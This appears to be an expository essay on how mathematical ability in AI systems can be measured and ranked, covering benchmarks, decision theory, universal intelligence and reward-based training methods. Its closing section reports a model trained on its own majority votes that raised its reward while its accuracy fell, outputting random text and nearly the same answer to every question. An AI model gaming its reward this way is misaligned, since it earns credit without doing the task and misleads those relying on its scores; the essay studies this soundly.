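Some programs combine several of these signs. For example, the one in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) scores a concept or theorem on features such as how many others connect to it, but someone or something still has to decide how much each feature counts.

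That leaves mathematicians' judgement, which most people use in practice. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, sorts unsolved problems into tiers of significance for another of its tests, and its *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that the tiers are based on mathematicians' opinions. Expert judgement immediately excludes the sums and the secret primes, but it also reflects the experts' goals, training and fashions. Thurston saw how much fashion can matter after he proved a series of important theorems about foliations, a subject in geometry. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it, although Thurston thought plenty of interesting questions remained.

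### Being good at something and being good for something

Peter Geach drew a distinction in *Good and Evil* (1956) that helps to explain what the trivial theorems show. He argued that "good" works less like "red" than like "big". A big flea is a small animal, so one can't tell whether something is big without knowing what kind of thing it is being judged as. Similarly, a good burglar may be a bad neighbour, so "good" has no definite meaning until one specifies the kind of thing it describes.

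Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished several kinds of goodness in *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). He called being good at an activity, such as chess, "technical goodness". It differs from the goodness of a tool that serves a purpose well, and from the goodness of something that is good for a person, as exercise is good for the heart. A burglar can be good at opening locks even though this is bad for the people he robs.

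The program that lists sums is extremely good at proving sums. The objection shows that its theorems are almost useless, but it doesn't show any fault in how the program proves them. The checker therefore still works as a standard for being good at proving given statements. It fails only as a standard for being good at mathematics as a whole, for the reason Geach gave. Whether the program is a superb mathematician or a hopeless one depends on whether a mathematician is someone who produces truths or someone who helps people understand shapes and numbers.

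Skill at posing problems and forming concepts is harder to separate from the value of what it produces. A chess player can be good at chess even if chess is a waste of time, but it would be odd to call someone good at posing problems if none of those problems ever led to anything, unless they were at least beautiful or surprising. Being good at these activities seems to mean producing things that are good for something, even if that is only more mathematics.

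Mathematicians can enjoy work for its beauty, and judge it by that standard, even if it does no good for anyone outside mathematics. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out that beautiful mathematics need not serve any useful purpose, and that pursuing beauty may even lead mathematicians to produce harmful work.

### Whether mathematics has standards of its own

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that science does not simply aim at truth, because there are far too many truths and most are pointless. He compared scientific theories to maps. A map of the London Underground leaves out hills and houses and distorts distances, but it suits passengers who want to know where to change trains. No single map shows everything, and which features are significant depends on what people want to do or are curious about. Kitcher's argument was about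 the sciences, but much the same applies to mathematics, where the list of possible sums is endless. In *The Nature of Mathematical Knowledge* (1983), he had already described mathematics as a practice that changes over time and includes the questions mathematicians regard as important.

Thurston thought mathematics had an aim, though he would probably have agreed that it isn't truth. In his account, mathematicians succeed when they help people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math." He criticized the common picture of mathematics as moving from definitions to theorems to proofs, partly because it doesn't explain where the questions come from. He also thought that the uproar over the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved with a massive computer calculation, arose because people wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about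 the theorem's truth.

The standard of understanding doesn't depend on bridges, codes or any other use, but it does depend on the person, since a concept that makes everything clear to one mathematician can be useless to another. Thurston lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including as a rate of change, as the slope of a line, and as what one sees when looking at the function under increasingly powerful microscopes. He then jumps to number 37, a sentence about connections on bundles that would mystify most students.

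Thurston wrote the essay in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized speculative mathematics and used some of his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote him often forget this, and that he was defending the integrity of his mathematics. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about assuming that what satisfied him would satisfy others. This is a reasonable worry about using understanding as a standard, since someone has to decide whose understanding counts.

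In his 2007 essay, Tao lists 21 kinds of good mathematics, including strong technique, useful lemmas, clear teaching, elegant proofs and a fruitful set of conjectures. He finds no obvious way to rank them and considers most of them, with the notable exception of rigour, partly subjective. A field's needs also depend on its condition. One field may be short of solutions to pressing problems, while another has plenty of results but no theory to organize them. A new proof of an old theorem could meet a need in the second field but not in the first.

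Tao also noticed that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds, which complicates the apparent support for Kitcher. For example, Erdős and Turán had the taste to ask a good question, which led Szemerédi to a technical achievement that produced a tool with many unexpected applications. Tao tentatively conjectures that there may be a universal notion of good mathematics, and that his 21 kinds are different routes to it or different stages of the same story.

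If Tao is right, it wouldn't matter so much which kind of quality mathematicians pursued, because the others would tend to follow. But one success story is weak evidence for this, and in his 2026 lecture Tao explains why the pattern might not last. Mathematicians could use solved problems as a rough measure of progress because solving a hard problem usually brought new techniques, new students and better textbooks. An AI system that produces many solutions need not bring any of these. Tao cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

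Tao illustrates this by trying to write down what mathematicians want from problem solving. His first attempt is to solve as many unsolved problems as possible. This would reward the many false proofs that famous problems attract, so he adds that someone must verify the solutions. Nobody may understand a verified proof, so he adds clear communication. Next he requires other mathematicians to digest and accept the result, and finally to work it into the standard theory of the field. A checker can handle the verification, but the remaining steps all refer to a community of mathematicians. Tao even says that a result should not appear in print if its authors can't give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a checker has accepted the proof.

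Kitcher's view seems to explain the trivial theorems better, but it doesn't imply that mathematics must serve outside interests. Wanting to understand numbers is itself an interest, and people who share it can apply demanding standards without asking what else their results are useful for.

### What current tests measure

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) put the best score at about 5% when Tier 4 was launched in July 2025. *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (The Decoder) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a corrected version of the set by June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that version in September. The changes to the set make the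 first score hard to compare exactly with the later ones, but they can't explain such a large improvement.

At about the same time, a pre-release version of the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3% on a different list, FrontierMath Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked its 68 conjectures from 652 open problems on his website about Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

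Several differences between the tests help to explain the gap. The Erdős problems were unsolved, and a system had to write its solution as a complete Lean proof, so a correct argument that it could not formalize received no credit. Bloom also wanted the most difficult and interesting problems, and required that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He describes the selection as a very personal judgement. For example, seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, a favourite subject of his and of Erdős. If he had included the site's obscure problems, many of which turned out to have straightforward solutions once somebody looked, the score might well have been higher with no change in the model.

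Even the count of two depended on a cost limit that people had set. GPT-6 Astra also settled Erdős problem 1 during the same run. The problem is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes. The result was not counted because it cost $405 at the model's actual prices.

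In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled three more of the conjectures, bringing its total to five at a total cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The 17 include solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so comparing that total with the 3% doesn't show how much one system improved.

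These results are strong evidence that AI systems have become much better at solving problems that people give them. They provide far less evidence about how well these systems pose problems. Adamczewski and Bloom make this point about their own test, and mention that the mathematician Daniel Litt often finds discovering the statement of a crucial lemma much harder than proving it. A system could settle all 68 conjectures without ever posing a question that a mathematician wanted to answer.

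The tests also give no marks for making a solution easier to understand. After a checker had accepted the disproof of problem 1, Bloom set out to understand why it was true. The model had built its sets from a sequence of matrices, but Bloom found it more natural to think of the sets in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), and he wrote a new sketch of the argument for other people to read.

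## When one ability is better than another whatever the goal

One ability dominates another if it does at least as well on every task or goal considered and better on at least one. GPT-6 Astra settled two of Bloom's Erdős conjectures and four other models settled none, so it did better than those four regardless of which conjectures matter most.

Most comparisons are less clear. Suppose three provers have these success rates:

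| Prover | Algebra | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 70% |
| C | 85% | 45% |

C dominates A, so anyone who wants proofs in either field should prefer it, even if they don't yet know which field they will need. To rank A and B, one has to decide how much algebra matters compared with combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. If algebra has weight w and combinatorics has the remaining 1 − w, their scores are

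A: 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.4w
B: 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.1w.

A and B both score 0.64 when w = 0.6. A is the better choice for someone whose problems are 90% algebra, scoring 0.76 against 0.61, while B is better for someone with an even mixture, scoring 0.65 against 0.60.

C doesn't dominate B, because B is still better at combinatorics, but C ties with B at a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.6. A system that starts as A would have to choose a weight before turning itself into B, but could turn itself into C without choosing one.

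Dominance also depends on how finely one divides the tasks. C solves more algebra problems than A, but A may solve a few that C can't, and someone who needs one of those solved is worse off with C.

### Information that helps with every decision

Checking an ability against every goal one at a time would be impossible. For sources of information, the statistician David Blackwell found a way around this in the early 1950s. He proved that one source is at least as good as another for every decision-maker exactly when the second is a garbled copy of the first, meaning that adding random noise to the first could produce the second.

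For example, suppose a gardener gets a forecast each evening that is right 90% of the time, on frosty and mild nights alike. Her neighbour hears the same forecast from a prankster, who tosses two coins and reverses the forecast if both land heads. This flips a quarter of the reports, so the neighbour's forecast is right with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

The gardener can't be worse off than her neighbour, whatever either of them is growing. If the 70% forecast were more useful, she could make one just like it by tossing two coins. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states the general result that garbling never raises expected utility.

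The other, more surprising half of the theorem is that if one source is not a garbled copy of another, the first is strictly more useful for some decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this geometrically. The patterns of behaviour that a source allows, such as covering the plants on 90% of frosty nights and 10% of mild ones, form a solid shape with no dents. If another source allows a pattern outside that shape, a flat surface can separate the pattern from the shape, and the tilt of the surface gives a set of payoffs for which the outside pattern earns more than any pattern inside.

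Many pairs of sources fail the test in both directions. Suppose half of all nights are frosty, covering the plants costs £1 a night, and frost kills them if they are uncovered. Forecast X always warns of frost but also gives a false alarm on 40% of mild nights. Forecast Y never gives a false alarm but misses 40% of frosts. A gardener whose plants are worth £20 loses 70p a night on average with X. She loses £1 with Y, because a missed frost is expensive enough that she covers the plants every night. If the plants are worth only £1.25, Y is better. She loses 55p a night with Y and 62.5p with X, because X's warnings are too unreliable to justify covering and she never does.

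*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore describes the ranking as a partial order. It is objective where it applies, but it does not rank every pair, just as dominance did not rank A and B.

Whether one ability is better whatever the goal also depends on who counts as a decision-maker. Blackwell considered people who assign a definite probability to each state of the world. The gardener's neighbour can't recover the better forecast by adding noise, since he would have to flip reports with a probability of −50%. However, *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) considers decision-makers with a set of possible probabilities and finds a looser condition. It allows negative numbers like this one, so the two forecasts rank equally. This seems to be because someone who knows a forecast's error rate can work out how common frost is from how often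 the forecast predicts it, even if single reports are unreliable.

### When free information is worth having

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before making a decision never lowers expected utility. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

The proof depends on the fact that people can ignore what they learn. Let e stand for a possible result of looking, P(e) for its probability, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a once the result is known. Then

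Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e).

On the left, the agent picks the best act after seeing the result, while on the right it has to pick one act for all results. Choosing separately can't be worse, because the agent can still choose the same act every time. The gardener with the £20 plants gains 30p a night from forecast X, because it saves her from covering them unnecessarily. Forecast Y leaves her no better or worse off.

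Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, points out that Good's argument applies to someone who learns facts with certainty and updates their beliefs by the standard rule. He extends it to people whose evidence is uncertain.

Good's conclusion still has exceptions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls it "clearly false" and looks for what the proof presupposes. For instance, someone halfway through a detective novel can sensibly refuse to hear who the murderer is. The usual defence, which Wheeler describes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, is that learning has a hidden downside in such cases, here a spoiled evening, so the information isn't really free.

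Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false even when looking is free and the information is reliable. They think the right advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way to do that.

A different exception matters more for agents with vague goals. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible theories of how they should decide, though this depends partly on how one treats a series of decisions. For example, suppose you are about to bet 40p that a fair coin has landed heads, to win £1 if it has. You know so little about your friend's cat that you can't put any probability on its being over six years old. Your friend now tells you, truthfully, that the coin landed heads if and only if the cat is over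 six. Your belief about the coin becomes as imprecise as your belief about the cat, and you may no longer want the bet, even though it looked good before.

### Why mathematics is a special case

Good and Blackwell were concerned with facts about the world, such as whether there will be frost, whereas a theorem follows from what one already knows. In the standard theory of probability, an ideal reasoner gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and can't be more confident of some axioms than of a theorem that follows from them. Such a reasoner would pay nothing to be told whether 1,009 × 1,013 is 1,022,117.

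An ideal reasoner therefore learns nothing from any prover. Mathematical skill is valuable only to reasoners who can't immediately see everything that follows from what they know, which includes every person and every computer. Good's theorem can't show that mathematics is always worth doing for them, because it assumes that information is free, and they have to spend time on mathematics.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald explained how a limited reasoner could take this cost into account in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated a computation as an action that is useful only if it might change what one does next. Roughly,

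value of a computation = expected utility of the act chosen after it − expected utility of the act one would choose now − cost of the time.

Suppose you are choosing between two phone contracts. One will save you £10. You think the other has an 80% chance of saving £6.50 and a 20% chance of saving £14, an average of £8, but you haven't done the sums to find out which. Doing them gives you a 20% chance of gaining an extra £4, so they are worth 80p before you count your time. If the time they take is worth 50p to you, the sums are worth doing. If it is worth £1, you are better off taking the contract that saves £10 without doing them. If the other contract couldn't save more than £9, the sums would be worthless however good you were at arithmetic.

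Working out the value of a computation also takes time, so Russell and Wefald estimated it by looking only one step ahead. Under their approach, the benefit of any particular piece of mathematics depends on the agent's goals and situation. Speed is useful much more widely, because a prover that finds the same proofs in half the time is at least as good as the slower one for anyone who can choose when to use the results.

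Mathematical beliefs can also be judged by a standard that doesn't refer to the reasoner's goals. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) considers programs that give every mathematical statement a probability and revise it day by day. A program has to buy and sell shares in each statement at a price set by the probability it gives that statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. The program is a logical inductor if, very roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

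For example, suppose a slow procedure always produces even numbers, but nobody has proved this. A trader notices the pattern and buys a share each day in the claim that the next output is even. If the program kept its price at 60 cents, the trader would make 40 cents on each share, and the profits would grow forever. A logical inductor therefore has to raise its price towards $1, often long before it could run the procedure to check a particular output. If no quick strategy can find a pattern, as seems to be the case for the digits of pi, the price of a claim that a distant digit is 7 should settle near 10 cents. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a program that meets this standard and proves that its beliefs become fully consistent in the limit.

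The traders serve only to define the standard, which doesn't require anyone to have the goal of making money. This is quite a strong example of a mathematical ability that can be defined without a goal. But the standard only covers long-run behaviour, so two programs can both meet it even if one takes a thousand times as long to reach sensible prices. It also gives no extra weight to interesting statements, so a good price on Goldbach's conjecture counts no more than one on a random sum.

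### Giving every task the same weight

A single score would rank every pair of abilities, including A and B. Giving every possible task the same weight to keep the score neutral doesn't work for search problems, where a program looks for good solutions by trying them one at a time. David Wolpert and William Macready showed in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that all methods that never try the same solution twice do equally well on average over all possible problems of a given size.

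For example, suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a coin, and you may open two of them. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. The first box you open holds a coin in four of these eight cases, and the second holds one in two of the remaining four. You therefore find a coin in six of the eight cases, whichever boxes you choose. No strategy can do better or worse, because the contents of one box give you no information about the others.

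Some provers can still be better than others. There is no possible case in which 7 is even, so a prover never has to do well in one. The theorem does show that weighting all possible worlds equally isn't a neutral way to compare general abilities. A world without any patterns then counts as much as one in which summer follows spring, and almost all possible worlds have no useful patterns.

Bruce Edmonds used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that it doesn't apply to their definition, because their definition gives different environments different weights. They allowed that another such theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, but didn't know of one.

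### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. Each environment gives the agent rewards, so it comes with a goal. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

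Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter justified this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Their example was a test question in which people have to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next. If simple environments count for more, agents that expect simple patterns will usually score better.

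The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which isn't the same as its difficulty. An extremely complex environment could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because it is excellent in one fairly complex environment and useless in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a simple program that records which actions have led to reward, repeats the most promising one 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random. A brilliant theorem prover that could do nothing else would presumably rank just as low. The measure may be reasonable for general intelligence, but it doesn't measure mathematical ability.

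Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Legg and Hutter offered the score as a definition, and thought people could build practical tests by running agents in a sample of environments.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends too much on simple environments. An agent's performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines its score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The paper instead proposes comparing two agents by a kind of election in which the environments vote. This avoids adding up rewards, but someone still has to decide which groups of environments can outvote the others.

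### An arbitrary choice of machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's formula needs a reference machine, which fixes the language. Changing the machine lengthens any description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. However, a translator of only 20 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change which of two agents ranked higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines were simple.

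*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect could be. It studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score because it maximizes expected reward using the same weights as the formula. Suppose AIXI's first action is to turn left, and that in one environment turning left leads to a reward of 0 forever while any other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. One can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight and divides the remaining 0.1% among all the others. The score still counts every environment, but AIXI, with its original weights, now gets no more than 0.001, while an agent that begins by turning right gets at least 0.999. A related method can bring any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, close to the highest possible score.

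They didn't consider these machines natural. One could exclude them by allowing only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then the choice of standard would be arbitrary. Markus Müller had tried to find a natural machine by looking at how easily universal machines simulate one another, but his method required a stable set of probabilities, which turned out not to exist.

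The choice of machine does much less harm in prediction than in action. With a poor machine, a predictor of a computable sequence makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because the evidence keeps correcting it. An agent's actions can prevent this correction. Leike and Hutter describe an AIXI that is convinced it will receive a reward of 0 forever if it departs from a certain routine. If the routine predicts only one bit in three correctly, the agent still follows it and does worse than random guessing, because it never tries anything that would show it was wrong. A standard for prediction can therefore be less arbitrary than a standard for action. Evidence also keeps correcting logical inductors, because new proofs appear whatever they believe.

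### Abilities and fixed behaviour

Ranking agents only by dominance would avoid arbitrary weights, but Leike and Hutter proved that it produces no ranking over all computable environments. Any agent and a rival that seems to dominate it must act differently at some point. One can then describe an environment that leads up to that point, rewards the agent's choice forever, and punishes the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't dominate the agent.

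Legg and Hutter gave an example in which noticing a pattern leaves a person worse off. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time, and asks "Yes or No?" Each time you answer "Yes", he gives you the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent person would have noticed the pattern and would answer "Yes" again, but this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots them. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer "No" and survive.

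This is compatible with Blackwell's finding that some information sources are at least as good as others for everyone, because Leike and Hutter compared what agents actually do, while Blackwell compared what people could do. Any fixed way of behaving will be wrong for some environment, but an ability that one can leave unused is an extra option. The gardener can always make her forecast worse by tossing coins. If C can prove everything that A can, it can also withhold a proof whenever failure would serve someone better, as the father does when he deliberately loses at chess to his daughter.

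Extra options help only if nobody responds to your having them. A casino may ban people who can count cards, even if they promise not to. They might then wish they had never learned, like the reader of the detective novel who wishes they hadn't heard the ending. Blackwell's theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it applies to situations like the gardener's, where the forecast has no effect on the weather.

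### Learning speed and "betterness"

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it with huge amounts of training data or by building in the required knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. AlphaZero, for example, became far better at chess than any child, but only after playing millions of games.

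Suppose two students can each solve 80% of the problems on an exam, one after studying 10 worked examples and the other after studying 100. If they knew equally little to begin with, the one who needed 10 is the more efficient learner. If she also does at least as well on every topic, she is the better learner however the topics are weighted. But if she had already read half the textbook, someone has to decide how many worked examples that is worth. Chollet's measure deals well with skill that comes from prior knowledge or extensive training, but someone still has to choose the range of tasks and how much each one counts. Chollet accepted this and thought that a useful measure should concentrate on tasks like those people face.

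The economist Robin Hanson made a more general complaint in a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagined that somebody had discovered a general theory of what makes things better and used it to build a machine that improved everything, including itself. This sounds silly because a better bridge and a better soup have almost nothing in common. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" is a word like "better", covering many mental abilities that people have to improve separately. In his view, minds improve much as cities do, through thousands of small changes rather than a redesign based on a single theory. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists the post among Hanson's main contributions to his long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI.

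Hanson's comparison is a fair objection to the assumption that a higher score on some general scale must mean improvement at everything. But it doesn't show that all improvements are as specific as those to bridges and soup. A faster computer helps with weather forecasts, chess and algebra, and better information helps with any decision that depends on it. We need evidence to determine how many mental improvements are that general, including evidence of whether skill in one area carries over to others.

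### How much one can rank without weights

Dominance would be rare if success at different tasks were unrelated. Suppose that, on each kind of problem independently, either of two provers is equally likely to be better. The chance that one dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two kinds of problem and 1 in 512 with ten. In practice, success on different kinds of problem is often related, and two versions of the same system usually differ much less than two unrelated systems. If a bug fix is the only change to a prover, the new version may well dominate the old one.

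In mathematics, you can also avoid choosing between A and B by running both and using a proof checker to see which has succeeded. Together they solve at least 80% of the algebra problems and at least 70% of the combinatorics problems, so the pair is at least as good as either prover in both fields. Adding C raises the algebra figure to at least 85%. Many other skills lack this advantage. For example, a writer with two drafts of a poem has no checker to pick the better one.

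A system that improves itself at proving could likewise keep its old version and use it whenever the new one fails. It could then still prove everything it could before, though it might take longer. Running two provers takes twice the computing power, so on one machine with a fixed deadline, each gets only half the time. The pair would then fail on any problem that A needs more than half the time to solve, unless B could solve it in its half. Deciding whether the extra combinatorics is worth those lost proofs again requires knowing which problems matter.

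Knowing the weights only roughly is often enough to make such a choice. C is better than B for anyone who gives algebra more than half the weight, so an algebraist can choose C without deciding whether that weight should be 60% or 95%. Likewise, an agent unsure of its goals may be able to rank its options by considering several candidate goals without settling on one.

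## How AI systems are trained in mathematics and who supplies the standard

The people who train an AI system in mathematics choose its practice problems, and so decide how much algebra counts compared with combinatorics. They also have to choose how to judge its answers, usually with an answer key or a proof checker. Researchers have also let systems judge their own answers, and some have given rewards at random.

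### Learning from an answer key

A large language model first learns to predict text, including a great deal of mathematics written by people. Developers can then improve its mathematics with a verifiable reward, a training signal that a program computes by checking an answer or proof. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest kind, which is 1 if the model's final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.

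A popular training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, set out in detail. It has four steps:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times. The attempts differ because it picks each word partly at random.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives the attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm computes each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are).
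4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the words in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the words in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the advantages are

(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 for each correct attempt, and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each wrong one.

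If 7 of the 8 attempts were correct, each correct one would get 0.38 and the wrong one would get −2.65. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the most effect. If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Nagashima foresaw this difficulty for a prover that can prove everything in its collection except Goldbach's conjecture.

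The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach famous in January 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned only from rewards for correct answers and for presenting them in the required format. Training raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. However, its reasoning was often hard to read because it switched between languages, which did not reduce its reward. DeepSeek wanted people to be able to read the reasoning, so when it trained R1 itself, it added a reward for keeping to one language, although this made the model slightly less accurate.

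*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still credited verifiable rewards with a central role in making language models more capable. Much of the newer research is on training models without an answer key, or on improving the judge during training.

### Checking every step

Grading against an answer key can reward bad reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. If a model did the same, GRPO would make every word of its attempt more likely, including the crossing out, because it applies the advantage calculated for the whole attempt to each word.

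A proof checker avoids this problem by examining each step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, uses a proof checker called Lean. To give AlphaProof enough practice, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into millions of formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted, using a method based on AlphaZero's. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, and a companion program solved a fourth, in geometry. Together they scored enough points for a silver medal, although some problems took them up to three days.

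Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually exceeds any number. In Lean, dividing one natural number by another rounds down, so 1/2 comes out as 0. If a translator forgot to specify fractions, the formal sum would be 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which never exceeds 1. A prover could then disprove the translated claim, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof, even though the original claim is true.

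This sort of translation mistake does less harm in training than one might expect, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is still practice at proving. It matters much more when somebody wants the answer to the original problem. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. A checker can't compare a formal statement with what its author meant, so somebody who understands both has to do it.

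### Letting the majority decide

Unsolved problems have no answer key, and writing one for a large set of new problems is expensive. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses test-time reinforcement learning, which has a model answer each problem 64 times and treats the most common answer as correct. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

A vote among a model's attempts at a question can be more accurate than a single attempt. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts, the majority is right about 68% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. Most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes.

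Zuo and colleagues trained models on the questions from standard tests without showing them the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model from Alibaba, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, and a version of Meta's Llama went from 4.6% to 10.0%. But one of Mistral's models fell from 0.8% to zero on the same test, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B did slightly worse on a set of graduate-level science questions.

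After Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on its own majority votes, its single answers were, on average, more accurate than its original majority vote on every test used. The original vote therefore did not limit what the model could learn. The vote is repeated throughout training, so a model that improves also gets a better answer key.

Surprisingly, this worked on the AIME, where the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at first. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the rewards were still correct. Suppose the true answer is 12 and the model's eight attempts give 7, 7, 3, 5, 9, 20, 31 and 44. The majority answer is 7, so the two 7s are wrongly rewarded. But the other six attempts get 0, as they would with a real answer key, so six of the eight rewards are correct.

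This explanation seems incomplete. In the example, the only two attempts that earn a positive reward both give the wrong answer, 7. Each gets an advantage of 1.73, so training makes that answer more likely. With a real answer key, all eight attempts would have got 0 and the model would not have changed. Training can therefore move a model in the wrong direction even when a high share of the rewards are correct. The improvement has to come mainly from problems where the majority is right, or from habits that the model learns on those problems and uses elsewhere.

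*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training reinforces a wrong answer when it is popular. Rewarding the answer increases its share of the votes in the next round, so training then rewards it even more often. The paper proposes checking answers with an outside tool, which can overrule the majority. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that the majority may share a systematic error, and adds that voting discards the information in less popular answers.

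### When agreement replaces correctness

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried a similar voting method on larger sets of practice problems. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times and tested it on separate competition problems. On two of the three practice sets, training on the voted answers worked about as well as training on the true answers, and at its best the model was roughly twice as accurate as before training.

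The third set, DAPO, has over 17,000 mostly competition-style problems. The model improved at first but began to decline after about 400 to 600 training steps, while a model trained with the true answers kept improving. The rewards from voting suddenly rose as the model's accuracy fell. When the researchers read its responses, they found strings of essentially random text, followed by nearly the same final answer whatever the question.

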